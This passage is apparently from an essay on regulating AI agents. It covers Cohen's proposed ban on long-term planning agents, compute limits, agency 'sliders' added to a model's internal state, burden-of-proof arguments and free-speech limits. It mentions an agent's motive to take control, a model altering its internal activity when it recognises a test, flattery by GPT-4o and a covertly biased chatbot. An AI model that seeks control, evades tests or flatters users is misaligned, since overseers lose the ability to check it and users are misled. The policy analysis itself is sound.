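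The definition causes more practical trouble. Cohen defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, which prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to do more for a given goal over a long period. Commercial models are hard to classify. He calls them a hybrid, because they get most of their ability from imitating human text but have also had some reinforcement learning. Developers are adding more of it, and Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that much research aimed to extend how far ahead the leading models could plan. A company can also connect models that plan only a short way ahead with ordinary software that breaks a long project into steps. The whole system might then be a long-term planning agent even though none of its parts is.

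The word "designed" leaves another gap. If a model acquired a long-term goal by accident, as Russell fears language models might, its developer could truthfully say that it had not designed the model to have that goal.

Enforcement would depend on a limit on computation, because that is what a government can most easily observe. Cohen called this proxy crude and wouldn't commit to a limit in the 10²⁰s or the 10³⁰s. A limit that is too high won't stop the first dangerous agent, and one that is too low will ban useful agents. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with the same computation, so any fixed limit becomes less strict every year.

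A ban in one country might only move the work elsewhere. Cohen suggested treaties with inspections, and export controls on hardware for countries that wouldn't sign, but the incentive to cheat would be strong. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen lists three ways to remove an agent's motive for taking control: making it pessimistic about uncertain outcomes, having it imitate people, and limiting how far ahead it looks. All three appear to make the agent less capable, so he concludes that only international coordination can avoid "a race to the bottom".

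Critics can therefore fairly complain about lost benefits. An agent that planned better than people over many years might run a vaccination programme or redesign an electricity grid. Cohen admits that the ban would cover some harmless systems, perhaps many, because nobody can yet define the dangerous ones precisely. He argues that waiting until somebody can is too risky. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the disaster seems, and there is no agreed way to estimate that.

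Other researchers have proposed narrower limits. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, objects to systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. This ability is easier to check for than a planning horizon, though a system could influence many people without writing any code. Osogami's limit on unsupervised actions is another option.

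Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure how much *agency* a model has and set a maximum, instead of banning a whole class of systems. They divide agency into how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it works without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal when something goes wrong. They hope to read these from the numbers inside the model, which would be harder to fake than good behaviour. Each would have a slider, which would work by adding a vector to the model's internal state:

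*h* ← *h* + α*v*.

Here *h* is the state at some layer of the network, *v* is the direction that corresponds to a trait such as persistence, and α is the strength of the adjustment. Regulators could then allow a research assistant more independence than an agent that controls a power station, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher settings.

Boddy and Joseph haven't built the sliders, though other researchers have used the same method to change a model's assumptions about its user's age or education. A model that recognised it was being tested might change its internal activity as well as its behaviour. Low agency also doesn't guarantee low influence, because a model with all three sliders at the minimum could still agree with everything its users said.

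### Who should have to prove what?

If nobody can list an assistant's possible effects in advance, a law could either require the developer to show that the assistant is safe before release, or leave the developer free until somebody shows that the assistant has done harm.

The best argument for putting the burden on the developer is that many real harms would otherwise never come to light. Suppose that some harm is *R* times as common among people who use a new model as it would be without the model. For any one person who suffers it,

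probability that the model was the cause = (*R* − 1)/*R*.

A civil court usually requires a probability of more than 50% that the model caused the person's harm, which means *R*, the risk with the model divided by the risk without it, has to be more than 2. Suppose a million users would suffer the harm each year anyway, and the model makes it 10% more common. The model then causes 100,000 additional cases a year, but each of the 1.1 million people affected can show only a 9% chance that it caused their own. On the statistics alone, all of them would lose. A victim may have a transcript in which the assistant urged them on, as in some of the lawsuits that followed deaths, but a slight bias leaves no such evidence.

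Only the company can run the comparison that would reveal those 100,000 cases, because only it can randomly assign users to different models. If the law applies only after outsiders have shown harm, the company has an incentive not to run that comparison. Some harms also can't be undone, such as deaths, the result of an election or, on Cohen's argument, the loss of control. Governments already make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, even though no trial can identify every effect it will have in every patient.

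Opponents of putting the burden of proof on developers can argue from the same premise. If the effects are impossible to list, no developer can prove that none of them is bad, so the requirement amounts either to a ban or to paperwork that officials accept at their discretion, which large companies could afford and their smaller competitors couldn't. Opponents can also point out that a drug trial has a known disease, a dose and an outcome to measure, while a general assistant helps with tax returns, divorces and poems, and its effects change with the news.

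There is also little evidence of harm. Eight weeks with a covertly biased chatbot converted only about one user in a hundred. Delaying updates can also hurt people. If a regulator had delayed OpenAI's update for conversations about suicide and psychosis by six months, people in crisis would probably have kept getting worse replies. Laws against fraud, defamation and negligence already apply to AI companies, and GPT-4o's flattery lasted only five days because users complained and OpenAI could undo it.

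We can see what the two sides disagree about by writing down when a delay for testing is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that a new model does serious harm, *L* the size of that harm, *c* the chance that the tests would catch it, and *B* the benefit lost in each month of delay. A delay of *m* months is worthwhile if

*cpL* > *mB*.

If *p* is 5% and *c* is 50%, one month of testing is worthwhile only if the harm would outweigh 40 months of the model's benefits. People who want to wait for evidence of harm think *L* is usually small, because a company can withdraw a bad model quickly. People who would put the burden of proof on developers think *L* is sometimes enormous. Cohen and colleagues also think *L* can be enormous, but they believe *c* is close to zero for an advanced planning agent, so they want a ban instead of more tests.

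Different systems therefore seem to call for different burdens of proof. The case for requiring advance proof of safety is weak for an update to an ordinary assistant, which its developer can reverse within days. But there is a good case for requiring the developer to keep a comparison group and publish what it finds, because it can meet that requirement. It would have to report which effects it looked for and how large an effect it could have missed. For an agent that nobody could switch off, waiting until harm has been shown makes no sense. Agents that are more independent than a chatbot but much less independent than Cohen's planner are the hard cases, because a regulator would have to guess how much of the harm would be reversible.

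### Free speech and state control

Rules about persuasion also conflict with free speech. People change one another's minds by giving reasons, and democracies depend on it. The most persuasive chatbots in the experiments persuaded people mainly by supplying facts, so a limit on persuasive effect would partly limit how informative an assistant could be. An AI can use the same ability to win support for a policy or to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory.

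American courts would test any such limit against the First Amendment. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material because it probably violated the right to free speech. It is less certain that a chatbot's replies count as speech. The mother of a boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI, and in May 2025 a judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that its chatbot's output was speech. The judge did allow the company to rely on its users' right to receive information. The case later settled, so no higher court ruled on it.

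Even if a model has no right to speak, its users have an interest in hearing answers that their government hasn't chosen. A state that controlled the main assistant's answers about a war or a minister would have the kind of correlated influence that regulation is supposed to prevent. China already requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Democratic governments can apply pressure too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards for truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order didn't restrict what companies could offer the public, but a company that wants government contracts might well give everyone the same model.

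An official who fines companies for biased answers has to decide what an unbiased answer would be. Some rules require less of this judgement. A law can forbid an operator from hiding who is paying for advice, require a company to keep a comparison group, or let outside researchers examine the results, without specifying what the assistant should tell anyone about immigration. The Digital Services Act is fairly close to this approach, since it deals mostly with assessments, audits and data. But the Commission also decides whether a company has done enough about risks to "civic discourse", and a company may have its assistant say what it guesses the Commission would like rather than risk a fine of 6% of its turnover.
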